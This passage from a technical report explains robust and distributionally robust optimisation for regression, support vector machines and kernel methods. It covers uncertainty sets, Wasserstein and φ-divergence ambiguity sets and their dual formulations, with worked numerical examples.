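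Now suppose that each entry of A can change by at most ρ. Each residual can then change independently by up to ρ‖θ‖₁, so the possible w fill a box. The longest vectors in a box point to its corners, and a corner has the same direction as r only if all the residuals have the same absolute value. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst-case length lies between

‖r‖₂ + ρ‖θ‖₁ and ‖r‖₂ + √n ρ‖θ‖₁,

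and that neither bound can be improved. With 100 data points and ρ‖θ‖₁ = 0.1, suppose every residual is 1. The adversary raises each one to 1.1, and the length grows from 10 to 11, by the full √100 × 0.1. If one residual is 10 and the rest are zero, the length grows only from 10 to about 10.15. No single penalty weight is right in both cases.

When features are rounded, the uncertainty set is a box around each data point, so robust least squares is not equivalent to the Lasso, even though ‖θ‖₁ appears in both objectives.

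Bertsimas and Copenhaver work out which combinations are exact when the loss is the p-norm of the residual vector. In the table, q* is the exponent of the dual norm, and k(p, q) equals n^(1/p − 1/q) if p < q, and 1 otherwise.

| Limit on the perturbation Δ | Upper bound on the added loss | Exact for every θ and r when |
|---|---|---|
| p-norm of each column at most ρ | ρ‖θ‖₁ | always |
| q-norm of all the entries together at most ρ | ρ k(p, q)‖θ‖_q* | p is 1, q or ∞ |
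| Largest singular value at most ρ | ρ k(p, 2)‖θ‖₂ | p is 1, 2 or ∞ |
| q-norm of each row at most ρ | ρ n^(1/p)‖θ‖_q* | p is 1 or ∞ |

The row for columns is a special case of a more general exact result. For any norm h, if the adversary may use every Δ that satisfies ‖Δv‖_p ≤ ρh(v) for all vectors v, the penalty is ρh(θ). Outside the exact cases, the bound is strict for almost every residual vector.

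An inexact penalty is still a safe bound, but tuning its weight may not recover the robust model. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that in some cases the robust problem and the penalised problem share no solution for any positive penalty weight.

It is easy to pick the wrong uncertainty set for the elastic net, which penalises both ‖θ‖₁ and ‖θ‖₂. The penalty corresponds to the sum of two perturbations, one with a limit on the norm of each column and the other with a limit on its Frobenius norm. Bertsimas and Copenhaver limit the entries of the first perturbation instead of its columns, but their bounds show that this generally gives a larger worst case than the elastic net penalty.

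### Support vector machines

In classification, a budget shared across data points gives a similar result. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, study the hinge loss when the adversary may move each point i by a vector u_i, provided that the lengths ‖u_i‖ add up to at most ρ. Let b be the intercept and m_i = y_i(x_i·θ + b) the margin. If the training data are not separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every point right, the worst-case total loss is

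Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i) + ρ‖θ‖_*.

This is the support vector machine objective, except that the standard version penalises the squared norm. As with the Lasso, the two versions give the same classifiers after a change of penalty weight.

For any data, the adversary can raise the total hinge loss by at most ρ‖θ‖_*, because moving point i by u_i lowers its margin by at most ‖u_i‖‖θ‖_*, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. If the data are not separable, the adversary can reach this bound. Every classifier then gets some point wrong, and that point is on the sloping part of the hinge loss, where any further fall in the margin raises the loss by the same amount. Using the whole budget on that point raises the total loss by exactly ρ‖θ‖_*.

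With separable data, the two problems can have different solutions. Suppose the data are a positive example at 3 and a negative one at −3, with no intercept and a budget of 1. Any coefficient θ of at least 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of zero, because even a point moved by 1 still has a margin of at least 1. The penalised problem minimises 2 max(0, 1 − 3θ) + |θ|. Its solution is θ = 1/3, where the adversary can still cause a loss of 1/3.

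An adversary who can move only one point, by up to ρ, causes the same worst-case loss as one who can divide that budget among several points. Xu and colleagues prove the theorem for every uncertainty set between these two, and for shapes other than balls. If a single point can move within an ellipsoid, for example, the penalty is γ√(θᵀCθ). They conclude that using the standard penalty implicitly assumes errors are equally large in all directions, and that rescaling the features to similar variances, a common step before training, is a way to allow for errors whose size varies with direction.

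If each point has its own budget of ρ, the norm moves inside each loss term:

Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i + ρ‖θ‖_*).

With separate budgets, the adversary can move all n points by ρ at once, a total movement of nρ. Xu and colleagues call this overly conservative, since it can add up to nρ‖θ‖_* to the loss instead of ρ‖θ‖_*. They cite experiments in which the ordinary penalty often did better than separate budgets when the errors were neutral noise rather than an attack. But the comparison depends on giving both adversaries the same ρ. An adversary with a shared budget of nρ can do everything that one with separate budgets of ρ can do, and more. The ordinary penalty is then the more cautious choice, because it adds nρ‖θ‖_* to the total loss, while separate budgets add nothing for points whose margins exceed 1 + ρ‖θ‖_*. The average hinge loss plus ρ‖θ‖_* is therefore an upper bound on the average loss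 when every point moves by up to ρ.

Limiting the total movement of the data is similar to limiting how far a distribution can move. Wasserstein balls do the latter, and they lead to similar penalties. *Optimal Regularization Under Uncertainty* (Leong, O'Reilly and Soh, 2025) uses these balls to choose the penalty function, and finds that the balls favour functions that change less steeply.

### Least squares with a ball around each point

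For the squared loss with a separate ball for each data point, the earlier expansion for Euclidean balls carries over to any norm. Averaged over the points, it is

(1/n) Σ_i r_i² + 2ρ‖θ‖_* (1/n) Σ_i |r_i| + ρ²‖θ‖_*².

The last term looks like the ridge penalty if the balls are Euclidean, and the middle term looks like the Lasso penalty if they are boxes. But the weight on the middle term is proportional to the average absolute residual, so it changes with θ. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* shows how this affects the solution at small, large and intermediate radii.

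When there are more features than data points and the rows of A are linearly independent, infinitely many θ fit the data exactly. The one with the smallest norm ‖θ‖_* is called the minimum-norm interpolator. The paper proves that it minimises the robust loss for every positive radius up to a threshold, and for no larger radius. The threshold is

ρ̄ = 1/(n max_i |α_i|),

where α maximises α·y subject to ‖Aᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

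If the residuals of an exact fit grow from zero to a small size ε so that the norm can shrink, the middle term rises by an amount proportional to ρε and the last term falls by an amount proportional to ρ²ε. When ρ is small enough, the rise is larger than the fall and the exact fit remains optimal, which is why there is a threshold. In ridge regression and the Lasso, small residuals add only about ε² to the loss, while the penalty falls in proportion to ε. The exact fit is therefore not optimal at any positive penalty weight, unless its coefficients are all zero.

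For the data points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with targets 3 and 4, the minimum-norm interpolator is (3, 4, 0). With Euclidean balls as the uncertainty sets, α = (0.6, 0.8), so ρ̄ = 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625. Robust training returns (3, 4, 0) for every radius up to ρ̄. Ridge regression divides this vector by 1 + 2λ, so for any positive λ its solution is neither an exact fit nor zero.

At the other extreme, θ = 0 is optimal exactly when ρ ≥ ‖Aᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. In the example, this threshold is 5/7 ≈ 0.714, so the solution goes from an exact fit to zero as the radius increases from 0.625 to 0.714. In synthetic data with 60 points and 200 features, the paper finds the same abrupt change at ρ̄, while the training errors of ridge regression and the Lasso approach zero gradually. For an adversary that changes the distribution, *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*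 (2026) derives a similar condition for the zero solution and extends the argument about the minimum-norm interpolator.

Between the two extremes, robust training can match ridge regression or the Lasso exactly. The paper gives three sufficient conditions:

- all the targets are non-negative;
- every feature has mean zero over the dataset;
- the robust solution satisfies ‖θ‖_* ≤ |y_i|/‖x_i‖ for every i.

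Under the last condition, no prediction exceeds its target, since |x_i·θ| ≤ ‖x_i‖‖θ‖_* ≤ y_i, so every absolute residual is y_i − x_i·θ. Because the features have mean zero, these residuals average to the mean target ȳ, whatever θ is. The middle term therefore has constant weight 2ρȳ, and the whole penalty is an increasing function of ‖θ‖_* alone. For some weight λ, the robust solution is then also a Lasso solution if the uncertainty sets are boxes, or a ridge solution if they are Euclidean balls.

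These restrictive conditions rule out an intercept, because a feature fixed at 1 does not have mean zero, so the model's predictions are too low by ȳ on average. The paper also derives an approximate version for features distributed symmetrically around zero that doesn't require positive targets. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, the coefficients from robust training with boxes were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso as the radius and the penalty weight varied.

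The interpolation result covers only the worst-case loss on the training data, for attacks of radius up to ρ̄, so it does not show that an exact fit is robust in general. For new data, the paper bounds the extra error from an attack by a quantity proportional to the attack's radius divided by ρ̄. This bound assumes that the interpolator minimises a norm that matches the attack. If the interpolator has the smallest Euclidean norm but the attacker can shift every feature, the corresponding bound grows with the square root of the number of features. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes earlier results in which models with more parameters than data points have the lowest ordinary error but not the lowest error under strong attacks.

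### Kernel methods

A kernel method replaces each input x with a feature vector φ(x), which may have infinitely many entries, and fits a linear model to these vectors. The method can do this without computing the vectors themselves, because the fit depends only on their inner products, which are given by a kernel function k(x, x′). The fitted function f is non-linear in x but linear in φ(x), and its norm ‖f‖ corresponds to ‖θ‖₂.

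If the adversary moves φ(x) instead of x, the earlier proofs carry over. Xu and colleagues obtain the penalty ρ‖f‖ for support vector machines in this way, again for non-separable data. With the popular Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the feature vectors are always separable, so the penalty is only an upper bound. For regression with a separate ball around each feature vector, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, derive the exact worst-case loss

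(|f(x_i) − y_i| + ρ‖f‖)².

They also combine several kernels by giving the adversary a ball of radius ρ in each feature space, which replaces ‖f‖ with the sum of the norms of the separate parts of f.

These results also protect against changes to the input itself. With the Gaussian kernel, moving x by u moves its feature vector by a distance of √(2 − 2e^(−γ‖u‖²)), which is about √(2γ)‖u‖ for small u. For γ = 1, a ball of radius 0.1 around φ(x) therefore covers every input within about 0.07 of x, so the loss above is an upper bound on the loss from moving the input that far. The bound can be loose because most vectors in the ball, which the adversary is free to choose, do not correspond to any input.

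Ribeiro and colleagues compared their robust method, using a default radius that shrinks as the dataset grows, with kernel ridge regression on the Abalone dataset, a standard regression benchmark. Both methods explained 57% of the variance in clean test data. When an attacker could move each test input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1, the robust method explained 39% and kernel ridge regression 26%.

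Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, work with input changes directly. Finding the worst input is now hard, because f(x) is non-linear in x, so they approximate f by its tangent at each data point. For binary classification with a loss whose slope is at most 1, such as the logistic loss, this gives the convex objective

Σ_i loss_i + ρ Σ_i ‖∇f(x_i)‖_*,

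plus the usual penalty on ‖f‖². The gradient ∇f(x_i) measures how fast the prediction changes near point i. For a linear model the gradient is θ everywhere, and the new penalty becomes nρ‖θ‖_*, the same as for a support vector machine with a shared budget of nρ. For a curved f the objective is reliable only for small ρ, because the tangent ignores the curvature.

Their experiments suggest that the penalty on the norm of f gives little practical control over robustness. Changing its weight barely changed accuracy under attack until the weight was very large, and then accuracy on clean data fell. The kernel's length scale, which sets how far each data point's influence reaches, had a clearer effect, and shorter scales gave more robust models.

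Exact fits can also fail badly in this setting. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the error under attack diverges for the minimum-norm interpolator of the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of very wide neural networks. When noisy data points lie close together, a function that passes through all of them has to change steeply in between, so an attacker can change the prediction a lot by moving an input only slightly.

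## How is moving data points related to changing the distribution?

The adversaries considered so far either move the recorded data points or change the distribution that the data follow. When every point has its own uncertainty set, the two kinds are equally strong, so ordinary robust ERM already minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. They differ when the adversary can share a limited amount of movement across the data and split a single point's probability between several locations.

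### Spreading a point over its uncertainty set

Suppose the adversary may spread the probability of 1/n at each recorded point x̄_i over X_i in any way, using a distribution Q_i that puts no probability outside X_i, while the target y_i stays attached to it. The data then follow the mixture

P = (1/n)(Q_1 + … + Q_n).

Let ℓ_i(x) = f(x·θ − y_i) be the loss when point i takes the value x. The expected loss under P is the average over i of the expected value of ℓ_i under Q_i. An expected value cannot exceed the largest value, so no mixture gives more than the average of the pointwise worst cases. The adversary can reach that average by putting all of Q_i on the worst point of X_i (or on points that come arbitrarily close to the supremum). Hence

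sup over mixtures P of the expected loss = (1/n) Σ_i sup_{x ∈ X_i} ℓ_i(x).

The proof does not use convexity, so the result also holds for non-linear models. In the earlier example with squared loss and a disk of radius 0.2 around (2, 1), the worst-case loss was 2.25. Spreading the point evenly over the disk gives an expected loss of 0.5, and no distribution over the disk gives an expected loss above 2.25.

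Xu and colleagues prove this equality in their paper on the Lasso, using another description of the mixtures. They allow P if, for every group of k data points, the union of the group's uncertainty sets has probability at least k/n under P. The two descriptions are equivalent by a version of Hall's marriage theorem. Mannor, Xu and Caramanis (2012) show more generally that the solution to any robust optimisation problem also solves a distributionally robust one.

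The equality does not change the fitted model, but it helps to prove statistical results. Spreading each point evenly over a small box gives a kernel density estimate, a standard estimate of an unknown density. This estimate is one of the mixtures, so the robust loss is at least the expected loss under it. Xu and colleagues let the half-width c of the boxes shrink to zero slowly enough that nc^(d+1) grows without limit, where d is the number of features and the added 1 is for the target. The estimate then converges to the true density. It follows that, for bounded data, the Lasso's expected squared error converges to the lowest that any linear predictor can achieve. Statisticians already knew this result, but the proof through robustness was new. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the same approach can guarantee convergence in some sampled problems where the non-robust version does not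 converge.

### Type-∞ Wasserstein balls

A transport plan describes how to turn one distribution into another by listing how much probability to move from each point to any other. The type-∞ Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the smallest distance such that some plan moves no probability farther than that.

Suppose every X_i is a ball of radius ρ around x̄_i, in the same norm for all points. If only features may move, the mixtures are exactly the distributions within type-∞ distance ρ of the empirical distribution. This is because any transport plan from the empirical distribution spreads the probability of point i according to Q_i, and limiting every move to ρ ensures that Q_i is supported on the ball.

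*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, by Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), traces this form of the result to Staib and Jegelka in 2017, Khim and Loh in 2018, and four later papers. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies the result to poisoned training data. If an attacker moves each training point by at most ρ, the clean distribution lies within type-∞ distance ρ of the poisoned one, because the distance is symmetric. The robust loss on the poisoned data is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data.

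The type-∞ ball is much less suitable for guarding against sampling error. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 10, and it is 10 in half of the sample but in 51% of the population. Matching the population requires moving 1% of the probability from 0 to 10, so the type-∞ distance is 10, however small the share that has to move. A ball of that radius would also let the adversary turn every 0 into a 10. Selvi and colleagues cite the need for very large radii as one reason to use a different distance. They add that the ball ignores errors in the labels.

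### A shared transport budget

The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the probability has to travel. In the example it is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A type-1 ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution therefore contains every mixture with

(1/n) Σ_i E_{Q_i}‖x − x̄_i‖ ≤ ε,

where Q_i may now reach any distance. The adversary can leave most points alone, move a few of them far, or send a small part of one point's probability a long way.

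Finding the worst distribution in this ball is a maximisation over infinitely many candidates. To bound it, let λ ≥ 0 be a price per unit of distance for moving probability. Every distribution in the ball leaves some of the budget ε unspent, or none, so adding λ times the unspent part cannot lower the expected loss:

(1/n) Σ_i E_{Q_i}[ℓ_i(x)] ≤ λε + (1/n) Σ_i E_{Q_i}[ℓ_i(x) − λ‖x − x̄_i‖].

The limit on the average distance has now disappeared from the choice of the Q_i, and each point can be considered separately. Replacing each expected value on the right by a supremum gives weak duality. Minimising over the price then gives the dual problem:

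minimise over λ ≥ 0: λε + (1/n) Σ_i sup_x [ℓ_i(x) − λ‖x − x̄_i‖].

The adversary moves each data point to maximise its loss minus a penalty for the move, which is scaled by λ. If λ is too small, the moves that achieve this maximum exceed the budget ε, and the bound is too high. If λ is very large, the term λε becomes large and raises the bound.

The bound is exact for a suitable multiplier λ. Let V(u) be the worst expected loss with a budget of u. If we mix two distributions, their losses and transport costs mix in the same proportions, so V is concave. When V is finite, there is therefore a straight line, with slope λ, that touches its graph at u = ε and never falls below it. A distribution with transport cost u then has an expected loss of at most V(ε) + λ(u − ε), so its expected loss minus λu is at most V(ε) − λε. Without a budget, the largest value of this difference is the average of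 the suprema in the dual, so the dual value is at most V(ε). By weak duality it is also at least V(ε), so the two are equal. The optimal λ is the slope of V at ε, which is the extra expected loss per extra unit of budget.

### Conditions for an exact dual

Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality under three conditions:

- the radius is positive;
- the expected loss under the central distribution is not minus infinity;
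- the loss is upper semicontinuous in the data, which means that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby.

The five losses in this report satisfy the last two conditions on any finite dataset. The radius condition matters for squared loss. With a radius of zero, the type-1 ball contains only the empirical distribution, so the worst expected loss is the average loss over the data. But the dual value is infinite if θ ≠ 0, because the squared loss eventually exceeds any multiple of the distance a point moves.

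Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) and, separately, Zhao and Guan (2018) proved duality for type-1 balls around a discrete distribution. Blanchet and Murthy (2019) and Gao and Kleywegt (2023) extended the result to general transport costs and central distributions, including continuous ones. Kuhn and colleagues credit the short proof through convex analysis to Zhang, Yang and Gao (2024).

These conditions do not require the loss to be concave in x, whereas the earlier theorem of Ben-Tal and colleagues did. The duality works because the expected loss is linear in the distribution, whatever the shape of the loss. The suprema may still be hard to compute. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, by Piat, Fadili and colleagues, notes that a supremum inside an average also makes it difficult to minimise over λ. For linear predictors with convex losses, the dual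 objective is jointly convex in θ and λ, so λ can be treated as one more variable if the suprema have a usable form.

### Lipschitz losses give a norm penalty

A loss has Lipschitz constant L if a change of t in its argument never changes the loss by more than L|t|. The smallest such constant is 1 for the absolute, hinge and logistic losses, and δ for the Huber loss. The squared loss has no Lipschitz constant.

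Suppose f is convex with smallest Lipschitz constant L, and the features can take any values. Moving point i by a distance t changes the prediction by at most t‖θ‖_*, and so the loss by at most Lt‖θ‖_*. If λ is at least L‖θ‖_*, no move is worth its cost, and the supremum is the loss at the recorded point. If λ is smaller, the supremum is infinite. A convex loss approaches its steepest slope far out in at least one direction, so beyond some distance every further step in that direction gains more than it costs. The best price is therefore L‖θ‖_*, and the worst expected loss is

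(1/n) Σ_i f(r_i) + εL‖θ‖_*,

where r_i is the residual at the recorded point, or the margin in classification.

An adversary who moves each point by at most ε may be much weaker than one with a type-1 budget, which limits only the average distance moved. Suppose ‖θ‖_* = 1, ε = 0.1 and every data point has a margin of 3. Moving each point by 0.1 can lower the margins only to 2.9, so every hinge loss stays at zero. With the type-1 budget, the adversary can move 1% of the probability a distance of 10. The margin there falls to −7 and the loss rises to 8, so the average loss is 0.08. Moving 0.1% a distance of 100 gives an average of 0.098. The averages approach 0.1, the value of the penalty, but no distribution within the budget reaches it.

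In the earlier result on support vector machines, the adversary had to move whole points, and the penalty was exact only for data that no linear classifier separates. If the adversary can also split points, the penalty is exact for all data. In the example, moving one whole point out of n gives an average of 0.1 − 2/n (for n of at least 20), so the advantage of splitting shrinks as the dataset grows. Piat and colleagues report a general bound of this kind from earlier work, in which the gap is at most a constant divided by n.

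### Flipping labels at a cost

The transport distance can also include the labels. Selvi and colleagues add κ to the distance that the features move whenever the label changes. A transport distance of at most ε then allows at most a fraction ε/κ of the labels to flip. This avoids the earlier problem, where unlimited flips made training pointless.

With the logistic loss, the dual stays simple. Flipping the label of a point with margin m changes its margin to −m, and log(1 + e^m) is exactly m more than log(1 + e^(−m)). The adversary therefore gains m and pays λκ, so the training problem is

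minimise over θ and λ ≥ ‖θ‖_*: λε + (1/n) Σ_i [f(m_i) + max(0, m_i − λκ)].

Suppose ‖θ‖_* = 1 and κ = 2. Flipping the label of a point with margin 3 raises the loss by 3 and uses 2 units of budget, an increase of 1.5 per unit, while moving features raises the loss by at most 1 per unit. The adversary therefore prefers to flip the labels of points that the model classifies correctly with a large margin. If enough points have such margins, the optimal dual variable rises above ‖θ‖_*, and the worst-case loss is no longer the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty.

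### Features that must stay in a known range

The norm penalty can protect against data that could never occur. For example, an adversary who moves 0.1% of the probability a distance of 100 may create a flat with a negative number of rooms. If the features must lie in a convex set C, the supremum in the dual is taken only over C. The dual multiplier can then fall below L‖θ‖_*, because the adversary can no longer gain by moving points ever further away.

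Suppose we use the hinge loss with one feature, θ = 1 and a positive example recorded at x = 3, and the feature must lie between 0 and 4. The largest possible loss is 1, at x = 0, a distance of 3 from the example. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can move one thirtieth of the probability there, for an expected loss of 0.033. Without the restriction on the feature, the penalty was 0.1, three times as much. The restriction therefore reduces the increase in worst-case expected loss per unit of ε from 1 to 1/3.

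With more features, the supremum over C usually has no closed form, but we can dualise it if f is piecewise linear. Write f(z) as the largest of several linear pieces a_k z + b_k, and let C be the polytope {x : Dx ≤ g}. For each piece, the adversary maximises a linear function minus a distance, which is concave in x. Now take a vector of multipliers μ ≥ 0 with ‖a_kθ − Dᵀμ‖_* ≤ λ. For every x in C,

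a_kθ·(x − x̄_i) = (a_kθ − Dᵀμ)·(x − x̄_i) + μ·D(x − x̄_i) ≤ λ‖x − x̄_i‖ + μ·(g − Dx̄_i).

The first term on the right is the cost of the move, and the second uses the recorded point's slack, g − Dx̄_i. Strong duality supplies multipliers that make the bound exact. The robust problem is therefore

minimise λε + (1/n) Σ_i s_i, subject to, for every i and k,
a_k r_i + b_k + μ_ik·(g − Dx̄_i) ≤ s_i, ‖a_kθ − Dᵀμ_ik‖_* ≤ λ, μ_ik ≥ 0.

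In the one-feature example, the multiplier for the lower limit is 2/3, which reduces the slope from 1 to 1/3. Setting all multipliers to zero gives the norm penalty again, so knowing the limits cannot raise the worst-case loss. For a set C with curved sides, the multipliers come from a dual cone, under the same conditions as for uncertainty sets.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) derived finite convex programs of this kind for type-1 balls. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) worked out both the penalty and the version with restricted features for linear regression and classification.

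Computing the tighter bound requires solving a much larger optimisation problem. For 1,000 data points with 30 features in a box, the hinge loss needs 60,000 multipliers and the absolute loss needs 120,000, while the norm penalty needs none. Curved losses such as the logistic loss are not made of finitely many linear pieces, and a convex function minus a distance is not always concave. For these losses, the norm penalty is still a valid upper bound.

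### Squared loss: 34 against 36

For squared loss, the worst-case average over a type-1 ball is infinite without limits on the features. Take two data points with residuals 1 and 7, so the average squared loss is 25, and let ε = 1 and ‖θ‖_* = 1. Moving 1% of the total probability a distance of 100 from the second point can raise the residual for that 1% to 107 and the average loss to 139. Moving smaller shares further within the same ball can raise the average without limit.

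The type-2 Wasserstein distance averages the squared distances and then takes the square root, so long moves cost much more. In the dual, λε² replaces λε, and the squared distance replaces the distance. If the adversary moves point i by a distance t in the worst direction, the term to maximise is

(|r_i| + t‖θ‖_*)² − λt².

This is unbounded if λ is less than ‖θ‖_*². For larger λ, setting the derivative to zero gives t = ‖θ‖_*|r_i|/(λ − ‖θ‖_*²) and a maximum of λr_i²/(λ − ‖θ‖_*²). Let M be the average of the r_i². The dual problem is to minimise

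λε² + Mλ/(λ − ‖θ‖_*²)

over λ. The minimum is at λ = ‖θ‖_*² + ‖θ‖_*√M/ε, where the worst expected loss is

(√M + ε‖θ‖_*)².

In the example, √M = 5, so the type-2 ball gives (5 + 1)² = 36. An adversary who moves each point by at most 1 gets only (2² + 8²)/2 = 34.

| Adversary | Distances moved | New residuals | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 1 and 7 | 25 |
| Each point by at most 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 8 | 34 |
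| Type-2 ball of radius 1 | 0.2 and 1.4 | 1.2 and 8.4 | 36 |

The type-2 value can't be smaller than the type-∞ value, because moving every point by at most 1 also keeps the average squared distance at or below 1. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues show that the type-p distance never decreases as p grows, so for a given radius the type-2 ball contains the type-∞ ball. Here the type-2 value is strictly larger because the adversary can move the point with the small residual less and the point with the large residual more, and each unit of movement increases the square of the large residual by more. The best plan moves each point in proportion to its residual, which multiplies both residuals by 1.2.

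The gap has a simple formula. Expanding both worst-case losses gives the same first and last terms, and the difference is

2ε‖θ‖_*(√M − average of |r_i|).

In the example, the gap is 2 × (5 − 4) = 2. It is zero only if all residuals have the same absolute value (or if θ = 0). It shrinks in proportion to ε, so with a radius of 0.1 it is 26.01 − 25.81 = 0.2. Piat and colleagues prove that for continuous losses on a closed and bounded data space, the gap between the two adversaries is at most a constant times ε. They use this bound to replace the distributional problem with the pointwise one when the radius is small.

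For linear models with squared loss, the type-2 problem is the easier of the two to interpret. The square root of its worst-case expected loss is √M + ε‖θ‖_*, the same penalised loss that results from a joint limit on errors in the data matrix.

### Newer losses and distances

Zhen and colleagues extend the finite convex programs to transport costs other than powers of a norm. They derive a minimisation that can go inside a training problem and a maximisation that finds a worst-case distribution. An analyst can use the maximisation to check whether the data the model is protected against are plausible.

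Other recent work changes the loss. Selvi and colleagues combine separate and shared limits to protect logistic regression against both attacks and sampling error. If an attacker can move each point by up to α, the worst-case logistic loss is still convex and Lipschitz in the recorded features, so a type-1 ball can be placed on top of it. If both movements use the same norm and labels cannot change, the objective is

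(1/n) Σ_i f(m_i − α‖θ‖_*) + ε‖θ‖_*.

The worst case still has a closed form, although the adversary now moves the data twice.

Al Taha and Bitar (2026) use conditional value-at-risk to account for large prediction errors in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Conditional value-at-risk at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, so α = 1 gives the ordinary expected loss. They use a type-2 ball, squared error and linear predictors with an intercept, and let the adversary move targets as well as features. Earlier exact duals for the expected value of a quadratic loss assumed that the central distribution was elliptical (like the normal distribution) or had a density. An empirical distribution has no density and is generally not elliptical. Al Taha and Bitar's dual needs only finite second moments, and for a finite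 dataset it becomes an exact semidefinite program.

They tested the method by predicting 24 hourly electricity prices from 48 features. The program has one 97-by-97 matrix constraint for each training day, so it is much larger than a norm-penalised regression. For a single target and α = 1, such a program is unnecessary because the closed form above applies. In that closed form, √(‖θ‖₂² + 1) replaces ‖θ‖_* because the target can also move.

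In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define an ambiguity set without using a transport distance. The set contains the distributions that satisfy a limit on the second moment and under which no allowed θ has an expected loss more than ε above its average loss on the data. One motive is how fast the radius shrinks as the sample size n grows. In standard calculations for Wasserstein balls with d > 2 uncertain quantities, the radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it when d = 30 takes about a billion times as much data. For the new set, the rate is close to n^(−1/2) in any dimension, so halving the radius takes about four times as much data.

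The set has one constraint for every allowed θ, usually infinitely many. Fang and colleagues keep only a random sample of these constraints, which enlarges the set and so overstates the worst case. If the loss is piecewise linear, the sampled problem has a conic form that solvers can handle. With the full set, the worst-case loss is by construction at most ε above the average loss on the data. So if the empirical distribution satisfies the second-moment limit, the robust model's average training loss is within ε of the lowest possible, which ordinary ERM attains.

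## What if the adversary reweights the data instead of moving it?

The adversary in this section changes only the weight of each data point, whereas an adversary with a Wasserstein budget can also put probability on values that nobody recorded. Reweighting suits data that were recorded accurately but in the wrong proportions. For example, a model trained on hospital records in which 5% of the patients are children may be used in a clinic where 30% are.

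Ordinary ERM gives each of the n points a weight of 1/n. For a fixed θ, let ℓ_i be the loss of point i. The adversary picks non-negative weights p_1, …, p_n that add up to 1 so as to maximise Σ_i p_i ℓ_i. Without a further limit, all the weight would go to the point with the largest loss. A φ-divergence supplies the limit. Take a convex function φ on the non-negative numbers with φ(1) = 0, and require

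(1/n) Σ_i φ(np_i) ≤ ρ.

The number np_i is the factor by which the weight of point i has changed, so equal weights have a divergence of zero. Kuhn and colleagues credit this set to 2013 work by Ben-Tal and others. They also describe a larger set that, for some choices of φ, lets a limited amount of probability move to values outside the data.

### Two multipliers for the whole dataset

Write t_i for np_i, and take a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the divergence limit and a multiplier η of either sign for the requirement that the weights add up to 1. For any weights the adversary may use,

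(1/n) Σ_i t_iℓ_i ≤ (1/n) Σ_i t_iℓ_i + λ[ρ − (1/n) Σ_i φ(t_i)] + η[1 − (1/n) Σ_i t_i],

because the first added term cannot be negative and the second is zero. Collecting everything that involves t_i turns the right-hand side into

λρ + η + (1/n) Σ_i [t_i(ℓ_i − η) − λφ(t_i)].

Each t_i now has a bracket to itself, so we can maximise the brackets one at a time. Let φ*(s) be the largest value of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0, which is the convex conjugate of φ. The dual problem is then

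minimise over λ ≥ 0 and η: λρ + η + (λ/n) Σ_i φ*((ℓ_i − η)/λ),

where λ = 0 stands for the limit as λ shrinks to zero. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the minimum equals the adversary's maximum if ρ is positive and φ is continuous at 1. Under those conditions equal weights satisfy the divergence limit with room to spare, as Slater's condition requires. However large n is, the dual adds only two variables to the training problem.

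### Exact for any model

As with Wasserstein balls, the dual is exact whatever the shape of the loss, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities. Unlike with Wasserstein balls, there is no worst x to search for. Once θ is fixed, the losses are n numbers, and given those numbers the dual is no harder to evaluate for a neural network than for a linear model. *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning* (Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet, 2019) expresses the worst case as the support function of the set of allowed weights, evaluated at the vector of losses.

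The difficulty of minimising over θ depends on the losses. Because t cannot be negative, φ* never decreases, so the dual objective is jointly convex in θ, λ and η if the losses are convex in θ. With a neural network, the objective is generally non-convex in θ, as in ordinary training, and a solver may stop at a poor local minimum. Theory for this case is at an early stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies a single neuron.

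Costa and Iyengar (2022), in *Distributionally Robust End-to-End Portfolio Construction*, use the dual in a two-stage system. A prediction model, which may be a deep network, forecasts asset returns. The second stage picks the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and risk, where an adversary reweights the model's past errors to maximise the risk. Duality turns this stage into a plain minimisation, so gradients can pass back through it to the forecasting model, and the system can learn the radius from data along with its other parameters.

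### Kullback–Leibler divergence and conditional value at risk

Three choices of φ cover most uses. The last column of the table shows the robust loss after eliminating one of the two multipliers.

| Limit on the weights | φ(t) for t ≥ 0 | φ*(s) | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | e^s − 1 | min over λ of λρ + λ log((1/n) Σ_i e^(ℓ_i/λ)) |
| Conditional value at risk | 0 if t ≤ 1/α, infinite beyond | max(0, s)/α | min over η of η + (1/(αn)) Σ_i max(0, ℓ_i − η) |
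| χ² | ½(t − 1)² | ½ max(0, 1 + s)² − ½ | min over η of η + √(1 + 2ρ) √((1/n) Σ_i max(0, ℓ_i − η)²) |

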